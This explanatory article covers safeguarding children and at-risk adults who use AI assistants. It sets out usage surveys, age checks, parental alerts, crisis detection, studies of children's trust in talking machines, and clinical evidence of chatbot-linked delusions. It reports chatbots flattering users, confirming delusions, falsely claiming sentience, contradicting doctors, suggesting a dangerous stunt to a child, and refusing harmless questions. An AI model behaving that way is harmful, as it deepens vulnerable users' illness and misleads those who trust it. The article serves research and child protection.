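# Safeguarding children and vulnerable users in conversations with general-purpose AI assistants

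## What safeguarding means when the conversation is with an assistant

A general-purpose assistant is a conversational AI system, used by text or voice, that a company offers for any everyday task rather than for one audience or purpose. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Alexa. Their designers mostly had a competent adult in mind, but their users include children, adults with dementia and people in crisis. Bereaved families have sued some developers. Safeguarding is the organised duty to prevent, notice and act on abuse, neglect and serious harm to children and adults at risk. Schools, hospitals and councils developed it for staff who meet people face to face, can see a bruise or a pile of unopened bills, and know whom to telephone. An assistant usually has only the conversation to go on, so its developer has to build some equivalent of that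 staff knowledge into the product or arrange for a person outside the conversation to supply it.

Older voice assistants worked from scripts. They converted speech to text, matched the text to one of a fixed set of requests (play a song, set an alarm, look up a fact) and returned an answer written by a programmer or drawn from a database. If nothing matched, the assistant apologized. ChatGPT and its rivals use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They compose each reply a fragment at a time and can respond fluently to almost any remark, including ones their designers did not foresee. Amazon began moving Alexa onto language models in 2025, so users can no longer tell from a product's name which kind of assistant they are talking to.

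A scripted assistant can't usefully answer a child who half-describes abuse unless someone wrote a rule for that sentence, but its makers can read the prepared answers in advance. A language model will produce some reply, but its makers can check only a sample of the possible ones. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, 2025) examines both approaches in software that plays a child so that new helpline counsellors can practise. It notes that rule-based versions may suffer from limited language understanding and little variety. In the study, 37 participants tried a rule-based version and one with a language model working within the rules, and found the second more believable. Believability helps a trainee counsellor, but it may also lead a lonely nine-year-old to confide in an assistant.

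Some laws also use the category "companion chatbot" for systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This category can include general-purpose assistants.

### Who uses assistants

A minor is anyone under 18. Separating children (under 13) from teens (13 to 17) is useful because the most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13.

Chatbot use is common on both sides of that line. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 67% had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, 71% of those aged 13 to 15, and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Asked which AI tool they used most, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% named one of Google's, and 1% named a virtual assistant such as Alexa or Siri. The last figure may understate the use of voice assistants, because respondents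 first read a definition of AI that listed chatbots, search summaries, image generators, learning tools and writing assistants, but not voice assistants.

The 40% counts only those whose main chatbot is ChatGPT, and more have tried it. A 2025 survey by Thorn, a US nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found that 78% of minors had used ChatGPT at least once, compared with 41% for Gemini (Education Week, 2026). The 78% is higher than Common Sense Media's figure for all chatbots together, so the two surveys probably covered different populations, and Thorn's figure is best read as a sign of ChatGPT's lead over its rivals.

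A second national survey, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), covered 1,211 respondents aged 9 to 17. It was published by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a research arm of Common Sense Media. It found that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had done so, which is lower than the 58% from March. The later survey was about screen media and reported AI use in free time, so it may leave out some schoolwork. By either estimate, millions of American children have used products whose terms exclude them.

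What minors use AI products for matters more to safeguarding than how many use them. Among AI users in the March survey, 57% had sought information or advice about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. Only 5% of all respondents would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else. The share rises to 14% among those who often feel lonely and 16% among those who rate their happiness at six out of ten or lower, so unhappy minors are overrepresented among those who would turn to a chatbot first.

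Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports lower figures for emotional use. It found that, as of autumn 2025, 12% of US teens had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Pew counted all teens, while the 37% covers only AI users, and "emotional support" is narrower than "personal problems". The two organisations' figures for overall use are close. In a Pew survey of 1,458 teens, 64% used chatbots and more than a quarter used them daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

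British figures look similar, though they cover AI of every kind. In *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), the UK communications regulator Ofcom reports that 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI and that 11% have used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". Many of the children did not appear to distinguish between AI tools, which is a reason for some caution about any survey of their favourite tools.

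The data on adults are less detailed. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% used chatbots every day in February 2026 and 51% did not use them at all. Those percentages do not separate people who are ill, isolated or in crisis from everyone else.

### Adults at risk, disclosure and changing vulnerability

England's definitions are a useful starting point because they set out the safeguarding duty in some detail. The main guidance for councils, health bodies and police is *Working Together to Safeguard Children*. NYSCP's *Working Together to Safeguard Children*, a summary of the 2026 edition by North Yorkshire's safeguarding partnership, describes a duty that starts well before a crisis. It includes helping as soon as problems emerge, protecting children from maltreatment inside or outside the home, "including online", and preventing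 damage to their health or development. The guidance defines a child as anyone under 18.

Schools have their own statutory text, the Department for Education's *Keeping children safe in education* (2015), whose current edition took effect on 1 September 2026. A draft quick reference for staff in the *Keeping children safe in education* (2026) consultation lists among its core principles that safeguarding is everyone's responsibility, and tells staff to know their designated safeguarding lead, the colleague who takes charge of such concerns. A teacher who hears something worrying can therefore report it to the lead the same day. With an assistant, the developer decides whether there is a person to receive the concern.

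The legal test for adults is narrower. Under section 42 of the *Care Act 2014*, a local authority in England must look into a case when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult meets three conditions. Gloucestershire County Council's *Adults with care and support needs* lists them: the adult has needs for care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. The Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) gives dementia, learning disability and mental ill-health as examples of why an adult may be unable to protect themselves. STSFT's guide *The Care Act 2014*, from an NHS trust in north-east England, says that "adult at risk" has replaced "vulnerable adult", a term people may find stigmatising.

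The statutory test determines when a council must act, and it leaves out people an assistant's developer would have reason to consider. For example, a healthy widower who starts sending his savings to a stranger a month after the funeral may have no care needs. A wider definition suits assistants, in which an adult at risk is someone whose care needs, illness, disability or circumstances make it hard to protect themselves from harm.

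A disclosure is a statement by which a person reveals, directly or in part, that they are being harmed or may harm themselves. Partial disclosures are harder to recognize. For example, a child may ask whether grown-ups are allowed to have secrets with children, wait for the answer, and change the subject. In a Thorn survey reported by Education Week, 29% of young people had turned to chatbots for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic, and 30% had done so after experiencing something scary or confusing. Most of those conversations will have contained no disclosure, but they are the kind in which a young person might make one. Developers cannot assume that a parent or teacher will find out some other way. Common Sense Media found that when a chatbot had shown minors something they felt was wrong for their age, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not.

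Vulnerability can be lasting or temporary. A nine-year-old will be a minor for nine more years, and a learning disability is lifelong. But bereavement may leave a usually steady person suggestible for some months. A manic episode, a period of abnormally high mood and energy that often impairs judgement, can begin within days, and the person may feel better than ever. Minors can be temporarily more vulnerable too. In a warning about AI companions, CHC, a Californian children's mental health organisation, singles out teens who are struggling with their mental health and those going through major life events and transitions.

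An account label works well for vulnerability due to age, because a date of birth doesn't change, but badly for temporary vulnerability. A box marked "vulnerable" would be out of date for many of the people who ticked it and left unticked by many who needed it, and some would reasonably refuse to tell a technology company about a diagnosis. Age is also only a rough guide to the capacity to cope, and an account whose restrictions end at 18 loses them on the user's birthday regardless of what else is happening in their life. A system has to rely largely on what the person writes or says to notice a temporary state.

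### The chain of protections

Developers' protections form a sequence, and the order matters.

1. **Establish age.** Age assurance is any method of doing this. The user may simply declare an age or show a document, or the system may estimate age from a face or voice or infer it from behaviour.
2. **Restrict what the model does.** A restricted mode is a set of model rules, filters and settings that the developer applies to accounts it believes belong to minors.
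3. **Give parents controls.** A parent links their account to the minor's, and can then set hours of use, change some settings and perhaps receive alerts.
4. **Detect danger.** Software scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking, abuse or another serious risk.
5. **Respond.** The assistant's next reply should be safe and useful to someone in that position, which may mean naming a helpline or encouraging them to speak to a trusted adult.
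6. **Escalate.** The concern passes from the conversation to a person who can act, such as a parent, counsellor, helpline or emergency service.

Getting a user's age wrong can disable much of the protection that depends on it. If a 13-year-old's account lists an adult's age, the restricted mode does not start, parents have no teen account to link to, and alerts meant for them have no recipient. OpenAI applies its teen settings to accounts it knows or suspects belong to teens, and it estimates age from signals such as hours of activity and topics of conversation. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that accounts its testers had registered as adult never switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even after the testers typed that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

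Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up, so some conversations have no account to label. Among 9- to 12-year-olds who use AI, 37% do so on a shared family device, where they may well be using a parent's account.

Errors at later steps have a similar effect. If a detector misses a disclosure, there is nothing to escalate. However well a developer designs a step, it can protect only the users whom the steps it depends on handled correctly.

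The dependence is only partial, because a developer can run detection on every account regardless of age. This matters especially for adults at risk, because the first three steps rely on the user being young and having a parent. An adult in a manic episode truthfully passes the age check, so any protection beyond the assistant's ordinary rules has to come from detection, response and escalation.

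### How to judge a protection

Age checks and danger detectors both sort people or messages into groups, and both miss some true cases and wrongly flag some non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. A developer who sets a detector to react to fainter signs will identify more people in danger but also flag more people who are writing a crime novel or quoting a song.

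Predictive value is the share of a detector's alerts that are true cases. It depends on the detector and on how common the danger is. When the danger is rare, people who aren't at risk vastly outnumber those who are, so even a small error rate among them can produce more false alerts than true ones. A detector that staff trust in a crisis clinic can therefore exhaust reviewers at a company whose product serves the general public. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and at that scale even a tiny false-positive rate would wrongly flag a great many people.

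Published tests often measure only part of this. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that after August 2026, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers judged warranted. This result measures sensitivity, although in the assistant's replies rather than in a detector's hidden flags. A set of prompts that all warrant a referral cannot measure how often the assistant would give a helpline number to someone who did not need it.

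For any protection, we can ask whether it exists, whether it performs as its developer describes, and whether it reduces harm. We can answer the first question by checking a help page or settings menu. The second requires a test, and the answer may depend on how much the developer promised. OpenAI offers linked parents safety notifications "in limited high-risk situations". The Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation. The Institute concluded that the alerts do not work as caregivers would expect. That is a fair complaint, but OpenAI's wording is so vague that it is hard to say the company clearly broke its promise.

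Such tests also have limits. In *US watchdog warns about ChatGPT for teens*, the education blogger Pedro (2026) notes that the assessment is a product review, that changes in the underlying models may have affected its before-and-after comparison, and that nobody calculated how closely the raters agreed. The Institute also gets some of its funding from makers of the technologies it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial independence.

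Test accounts cannot show whether a protection reduces harm to people. The Institute called the August launch a natural experiment, but the experiment compared the chatbot's replies before and after the launch and did not measure teenagers' health. Surveys can measure how real users feel. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users aged 9 to 17 feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use AI less than monthly or never, but it acknowledges that one survey cannot show whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use.

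Better evidence would come from comparing what happens to similar people with and without the protection. OpenAI switched on its teen features gradually, which in principle allows such a comparison. But the company holds the account data, while hospitals and schools hold most of the records that would show harm. Until someone links these records, a good test result doesn't answer the third question. A teen who is refused an answer may ask another assistant the same question, and an alert may go to the parent the teen is afraid of.

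## How children understand and trust talking machines

Children can trust an assistant by believing what it tells them about the world, or by confiding in it and expecting it to understand them, keep a secret or help. Developmental psychologists have a well-established experiment for studying belief, but they know much less about confiding, which matters more to safeguarding. Most of their evidence on both comes from older voice assistants that worked from scripts.

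### The selective-trust experiment

Selective trust is a child's tendency to believe some informants over others, according to their accuracy, familiarity or kind. The usual experiment sets two informants against each other in three steps:

1. Both informants name objects that the child already knows. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. After a few objects, the child has seen one good record and one bad one.
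2. The experimenter brings out an unfamiliar object and lets the child choose which informant to ask for its name.
3. Both informants name the object, but they give different names. The experimenter asks the child which name is right.

The child can't check the new name, so the final answer depends on which informant the child believes. Either informant can be a machine. If children believe an accurate machine over an inaccurate person, accuracy matters more to them than whether the informant is human. If both informants have been accurate, the choice shows whether the child prefers the person or the machine.

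PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes a study in which children aged 3 to 6 met a robot and a human. The children preferred to ask and believe whichever had been reliable. When both had been reliable, they chose the robot more often. Younger children tended to prefer the robot, while older ones increasingly favoured the human.

Other researchers show each child only one informant and measure how readily the child accepts its new words. Li and Yow (2024) did this in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, with 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The younger children trusted the inaccurate human more than the inaccurate robot, but the older ones did not. In *Robots versus humans*, Li told Asia Research News that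 such selectivity reflects an emerging understanding of what makes a source reliable.

Young children preferred the robot in the experiment where both informants had been right, and the human in the one where the informant had been wrong. A robot may attract small children at first and then lose their trust faster when it makes mistakes.

In a 2025 experiment, *Living in a digital ecology*, 180 Chinese children aged 3 and 4 each met one informant, which was a voice assistant, a robot or a person. The children trusted or distrusted the machines according to past accuracy, but they generally trusted people, even those who had been wrong. Children's beliefs about the informant's agency, meaning its capacity to think, intend and choose, helped to explain how much they trusted voice assistants and people. This association does not show whether seeing a mind in the device makes a child trust it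 or whether something else produces both. A British Psychological Society digest of an earlier experiment with social robots goes further, concluding that for young children to trust a robot, it must seem to have a mind as well as be accurate.

Children can stop believing what someone tells them without thinking much worse of that person. In *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019), one person repeatedly made claims that turned out to be false. Children and adults both quickly stopped believing the claims. Almost all adults decided that the person was misleading them on purpose, whereas children's opinion of the person's niceness, intelligence and intentions became only slightly worse. A child could likewise learn that an assistant gets facts wrong and still think of it as kind.

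### Facts, personal matters and rival sources

Children also consider what a question is about when deciding whom to trust. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022), in *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, compared an unfamiliar voice assistant with a person whom the experimenter introduced as her friend. Each of their two studies included 40 children aged 4 to 5 and about 40 aged 7 to 8. In the first, children heard both informants answer several kinds of question. With age, they increasingly trusted the assistant for facts and the friend for personal information about the experimenter. The same pattern appeared in the second study, in which children chose which informant to consult.

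The older children's choices make sense, because a device connected to the internet is a reasonable source on science and a friend is a better source on someone's private life. The younger children distinguished less clearly between the two kinds of information. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard and Danovitch, 2021), a conference abstract on the same kind of comparison, reports that 4- and 5-year-olds trusted the assistant even for personal information about the researcher and credited it with more human-like characteristics than the older group did.

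In the 2022 research, children were more likely to remember a statement later if they had believed it, so a child who trusts a wrong answer may go on holding it as fact. Having an assistant at home made no difference to whom the children consulted, so familiarity with the device doesn't explain the change between ages 4 and 8. Their ratings of how much each informant could know made no difference either. The families were mostly white and upper middle class, and children with less access to well-informed adults might choose differently.

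Children's trust in a machine also depends on the alternative. In Danovitch's work with 5- to 8-year-olds in China, children preferred information from teachers and peers to information from the internet. Older American children trusted a voice assistant for facts, but they were choosing between the device and a stranger, not a teacher whose job is to know things. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* takes such findings as evidence that children are more sophisticated about technology than adults suppose, and that people start out sceptical of unknown sources. That is plausible when a device competes with a good teacher, but less reassuring when a child is alone with a tablet late at night.

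### What children ask

When children choose their own questions for a voice assistant, they mostly ask for facts. In *Alexa, let me ask you something different*, Oranç and Ruggeri (2021) invited visitors at the Berlin Zoo to talk to an Amazon Alexa speaker. Of 54 children, 43 aged 3 to 10 managed to ask it something, averaging about seven questions each. Of these questions, 54% were about facts, 31% were about Alexa itself, such as its favourite colour, and 8% were requests for entertainment. The remaining 7% were about the child's own life, such as a sister's name, and came disproportionately from younger children with little experience of voice assistants.

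In Oranç and Ruggeri's study at a zoo, only 52% of Alexa's replies were relevant and correct. After a poor reply, older children were more likely than younger ones to try a different kind of question, which suggests they had noticed a limit and were working around it. Oranç and Ruggeri acknowledge that a zoo is an unusual place to talk to a smart speaker, because visitors don't need it to play music or turn on the lights.

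Lovato (2019), in *Hey Google, Do Unicorns Exist?*, studied more everyday use by leaving a Google smart speaker for about two weeks with 40 families who had a child aged 5 to 8. Usage logs from 38 of the homes contained 2,587 questions from those children. Culture, which included sport, celebrities and fantasy, accounted for 22%, science and technology for 19%, and questions about the assistant and practical matters such as the weather for 18% each. Lovato had encouraged the children to ask questions when she set up the speaker, so the logs may overstate their curiosity. In a Scottish questionnaire about smart speakers at home, discussed below, music was the most common use and asking questions was a distant second.

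The speaker transcribed about 90% of the children's questions correctly but fully answered only half. It refused 22%, usually with an apology. It did poorly on "why" and "how" questions and on requests that depended on an earlier answer. When a six-year-old who had learned the lifespans of two dog breeds asked why one lived longer, the speaker apologized instead of answering. It also refused requests for advice, including an eight-year-old's question about how to make friends. Some replies were misleading because programmers had written them for adults. When a five-year-old asked whether unicorns exist, the speaker joked that they were everywhere, and her mother worried that this made them sound real.

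After two weeks of this, 36 of the 40 children still rated the speaker trustworthy. The zoo visitors also rated Alexa highly for truthfulness, with an average of 2.85 out of 3. These ratings seem to conflict with experiments in which children stop relying on a source that makes mistakes. Children may keep trusting an assistant that admits it doesn't know because it is unhelpful but hasn't said anything false. "Trustworthy" may also mean something different to a child, which recent work with chatbots supports.

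In Lovato's study, several of the youngest children thought the smart speaker looked things up on a phone, as their parents did. Google's speaker often named the website it was quoting, but only one child in 40 mentioned hearing this. Naming a source helps a listener who knows what a website is, but several parents said their children did not.

### Feelings, thoughts and moral standing

In Lovato's study, 22 of 40 children said that the speaker was alive, mostly because it could talk or sounded like a person. They may have meant that it had a mind like theirs, or only that it was livelier than other appliances. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), in *The minds of machines*, separated these possibilities by asking about many capacities one at a time. They showed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and Nao, a small humanoid robot. They asked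 whether each could think, feel pain, get scared or know good from bad, and whether it was all right to hit it or yell at it. Children who said a device had a capacity were also asked how much of it the device had, which gave a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot).

The answers fell into three groups, labelled experience, mind and moral treatment. Children rated Alexa about the same as the humanoid robot on mind (1.06 and 1.19), and well above the vacuum cleaner (0.66). They credited the robot with more feelings and bodily sensations than Alexa. So a voice alone was enough for children to attribute some thinking to a device, but a body and a face made them more willing to imagine it feeling pain or hunger. Belief in all these capacities fell steadily with age.

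Children objected to mistreating the machines more strongly than their beliefs about the machines' minds would predict. On the same scale, the wrongness of mistreating Alexa averaged 1.95, almost twice its score for mind, and the wrongness of mistreating the vacuum cleaner averaged 1.84. Some of this may be respect for property. Duke Institute for Brain Sciences' *Kids judge Alexa smarter than Roomba, say both deserve kindness* quotes one ten-year-old who opposed yelling because it might break the microphone sensors, and another who thought the robot would feel really sad. Both would give the same answer on a questionnaire, so a child's politeness to an assistant is weak evidence that the child believes it has feelings.

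Older children are often unsure whether a voice assistant can think or feel. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 and interviewed 28 children in small groups, some as young as 6. Nearly all had a smart speaker at home. When asked whether the speaker had feelings, 28% said yes, 35% no and 37% maybe, and the split was nearly identical on whether it could think for itself. Yet 82% had classed such devices as artificial intelligence and only 1% as human. Knowing that the assistant was a machine did not settle whether it could feel, so on-screen reminders of that fact alone may have only a modest effect.

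In the interviews, children who lacked a good account of the technology came up with their own explanations. Some thought Alexa was sulking when it went quiet after someone shouted at it. Others thought a person typed the replies, or that one man had recorded every possible answer in advance. Several older children credited Alexa's cleverness to its programmers.

The way researchers ask whether smart speakers can make choices affects how children answer. In the American study, 58% of children said that Alexa could choose to act against its programming, though the proportion fell sharply with age. In the Scottish study, only 13% said that smart speakers choose to do things, but the children were older on average and could answer "maybe", which 32% did. When children can only answer yes or no, some who are unsure probably appear to hold a belief.

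### Sceptical or over-trusting

Many researchers worry that children trust these systems too much. Ragone and colleagues (2026) write that children often cannot distinguish a system that appears intelligent from one that is reliable and responsive to their needs. In 2024 Nomisha Kurian, then at the University of Cambridge, made a related argument about what she calls the "empathy gap", summarised in the university's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an 'empathy gap'*. A language model can sound caring while responding badly to what a child is feeling. Children are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as a human-like confidant, so they may tell it something important, receive an inadequate or dangerous reply, and not notice that anything is wrong. In one of Kurian's examples, from 2021, Alexa suggested a dangerous electrical stunt to a ten-year-old. She still thinks AI can help children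 if developers design it around children's needs, and she wants clear principles drawn from child development.

Kurian's argument depends on two claims. The first is that the machine will sometimes misjudge a child's state, which has to be tested on each new model. The second is that the child won't notice, which the evidence on selective trust supports at some ages and for some questions.

Even 3- and 4-year-olds stop believing a machine when they can see it making mistakes. But 4- and 5-year-olds who expect a device to know personal facts about someone it has no information about are trusting it too much. By 7 or 8, most children turn to a person for that kind of information, though they also rely more on the machine for general facts than younger children do. As children grow up, they seem to see the machine less as a companion and more as a source of facts. In Lovato's study, older children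 likewise found the speaker smarter and less friendly than younger children did.

That reliance is often justified, since a child can learn more about whales from a search engine than from most adults. It becomes over-trust when the machine is wrong and the child has no way to tell. In the Scottish questionnaire, 35% of children, and 40% of the 8-year-olds, said Alexa always gives correct information.

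The same questionnaire is the most useful source here on whether children confide in these machines, and its results are mixed. Most of the children (82%) did not tell secrets to their smart speaker, and 62% trusted it less than a friend. Among the 8-year-olds, though, 62% trusted it at least as much as a friend. Some children held back because they mistakenly feared that Alexa would pass their secrets to other people's Alexas. A few confided in it because it was a machine. One girl said that friends have mouths and Alexa does not, and a boy said that on a really bad day he talked to Alexa because he did not want to talk to a human.

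That boy is the sort of child Kurian has in mind, and the averages in surveys of typical children can easily hide him. But some of his schoolmates, in their last year of primary school, had noticed the gap themselves. They saw no point in telling Alexa a secret, because it would not take them seriously. One of them added that parents "will probably do something about it", whereas Alexa would offer adverts. Using an assistant that was bad at conversation had taught him a central principle of safeguarding, that a disclosure should reach someone who can act.

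### What changes with language models

Scripted assistants often misheard children, apologised and lost track of the previous question, so children could see their limits. Selective trust depends on such signs, because a child has to notice an error before trusting the source less. Language models usually make mistakes in the same fluent prose as their correct answers. They also keep track of the conversation and will readily discuss how to make friends. The scepticism that researchers observed in the 2010s may therefore weaken, even if children are no more gullible than before.

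The older experiments are also a poor guide to emotional conversations, because they mostly used object names and facts, in sessions lasting minutes, with children who had no particular need of the informant. But Common Sense Media's survey found that many minors now discuss feelings or personal problems with AI. Teenagers' emotional reliance on chatbots is a separate subject, and experiments with preschoolers reveal little about it.

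Direct evidence on young children and language models is beginning to appear. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 American children aged 5 and 6 make up stories with an animated red panda called Fluffo. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, generated Fluffo's dialogue. Each child told stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, with five questions for each type of ability.

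| Ability (score out of 5) | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Feeling emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |

The parents scored higher on every ability, but the gap for knowing and learning was small. Children this age evidently did not treat the chatbot as an ordinary object. It is hard to say how much of this came from the language model, because Fluffo also had an expressive face and a backstory about living in the mountains, and the researchers included no plainer chatbot for comparison. The older studies had already found that children of this age attribute minds to much simpler devices.

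Kim and colleagues also measured blood flow in the front of the brain with a light-sensing cap. Children who more strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity in a region associated with thinking about other minds when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. The researchers suggest that a parent helps a child make sense of a puzzling partner. But the session with both Fluffo and a parent always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and usable brain data came from at most 18 children. The result justifies further study of parents' presence but is too weak to show that it protects children. When asked whom they would like for their next story, half the children chose Fluffo and the parent together.

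A researcher checked every reply before Fluffo spoke it to the five-year-olds, so the children never encountered the errors and misjudged responses that concern Kurian. The findings therefore apply only to how children respond to a chatbot that behaves well.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots on top of language models, using sliders to set traits such as how confident the chatbot sounded. Those aged 10 to 13 set confidence significantly higher than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger group deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that the chatbots did what their makers intended. The older group more often linked trust to openness about limits and to confidence that matched the facts.

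The age comparison is exploratory, with 24 students in the younger group and 15 in the older, but it casts doubt on simple survey questions about trust. If a ten-year-old can call a deliberately wrong chatbot trustworthy, the 36 children who said the same of the speaker in Lovato's study may have meant only that it worked as a speaker should. Younger users also seem to like a confident tone, but Ozturk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. A developer who gives children a confident tone may therefore be removing a cue that would help them.

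Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Scripted assistants could do little of this. In the selective-trust experiment, an informant earns trust by being right about things the child already knows. An assistant that agrees with whatever a child believes could pass that test without being reliable, and the child would see no reason to doubt it on anything else. *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics with a voice AI chatbot* (ADM+S Centre, 2026) describes an Australian pilot designed to help young children explore sycophancy.

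*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* reports the finding most relevant to disclosure. In the first of its two experiments, researchers questioned children about an event staged for them. Either a language model or a human supplied the opening questions, which were meant to put the child at ease, and the later questions about the event were the same for everyone. Children talked more and gave more detail with the language model's questions, and their later recall was more accurate, although they liked both interviewers equally. A staged event involves no shame, threat or loyalty to the person responsible, so the result doesn't show whether an abused child would speak more freely to an assistant. None of the studies here specifically recruited children who were being harmed or who had nobody else to tell.

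## Harms documented among adolescents and adults at risk

Evidence about harm from chatbots comes from psychiatric records, chat logs donated by users, surveys, and a few trials with ordinary adults. Researchers can't ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot to see whether it makes them ill. This evidence covers teenagers and adults much better than young children.

A conversation can cause harm in four main ways. The assistant may agree with a false or hopeless belief, so that the person holds it more firmly. It may be so easy to turn to that the person spends less time with other people. It may give dangerous information, such as bad medical advice. Or it may lead someone to put off getting help, because talking brings some relief or the assistant contradicts a doctor. The evidence is stronger for the first two.

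### Delusion and mania

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. Delusions are often part of psychosis, in which people may also hallucinate or think in a disorganised way. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that chatbots contribute to delusions when sycophancy and confidently stated falsehoods combine with a user's existing vulnerability. For example, if someone says that strangers are sending them coded messages, a sycophantic model may help to decode them, whereas a friend would probably look doubtful.

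Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some of them through a support group. They used a language model to label all 391,562 messages for 28 features, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 78% of a sample. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, 37.5% credited the user or their ideas with grand significance, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient.

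These figures describe delusional conversations but don't show how common they are, because Moore and colleagues deliberately excluded logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users. If chatbots flatter everyone at a similar rate, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people became deluded. The researchers also found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic talk may have kept people chatting, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to engage in it.

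Most of the logged conversations (81%) were with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model known for sycophancy. Newer models do better on some tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on deliberately hard cases involving delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with company policy rose from 27% to 93% between August and October 2025. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested contemporary chatbots on conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways characteristic of such spirals.

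Two hospital systems have searched their records for similar cases. Researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee classified 28 of 215,712 mental health patients (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use.

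In 64% of the 28 cases in the Vanderbilt study, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in 21% it was the subject of the delusion. It rarely triggered new symptoms. Of these patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of a second group, who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. This is worrying for teenagers because, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the early signs of schizophrenia and related disorders tend to appear in adolescence and early adulthood.

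The 0.013% figure probably underestimates harm among these patients, because a case could count only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint of the same study, explains that the researchers found cases by searching for AI keywords. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

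Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with that model's sycophancy. The timing is suggestive, but other factors could also have raised the later count. More than half of the study period fell after the release, ChatGPT was gaining users, and clinicians were becoming more likely to ask about it.

### What case reports can show

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a case report, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinated voices. On her phone they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, and her doctors investigated physical causes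 extensively.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes the case of a man in his 30s. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the episode, as the title indicates.

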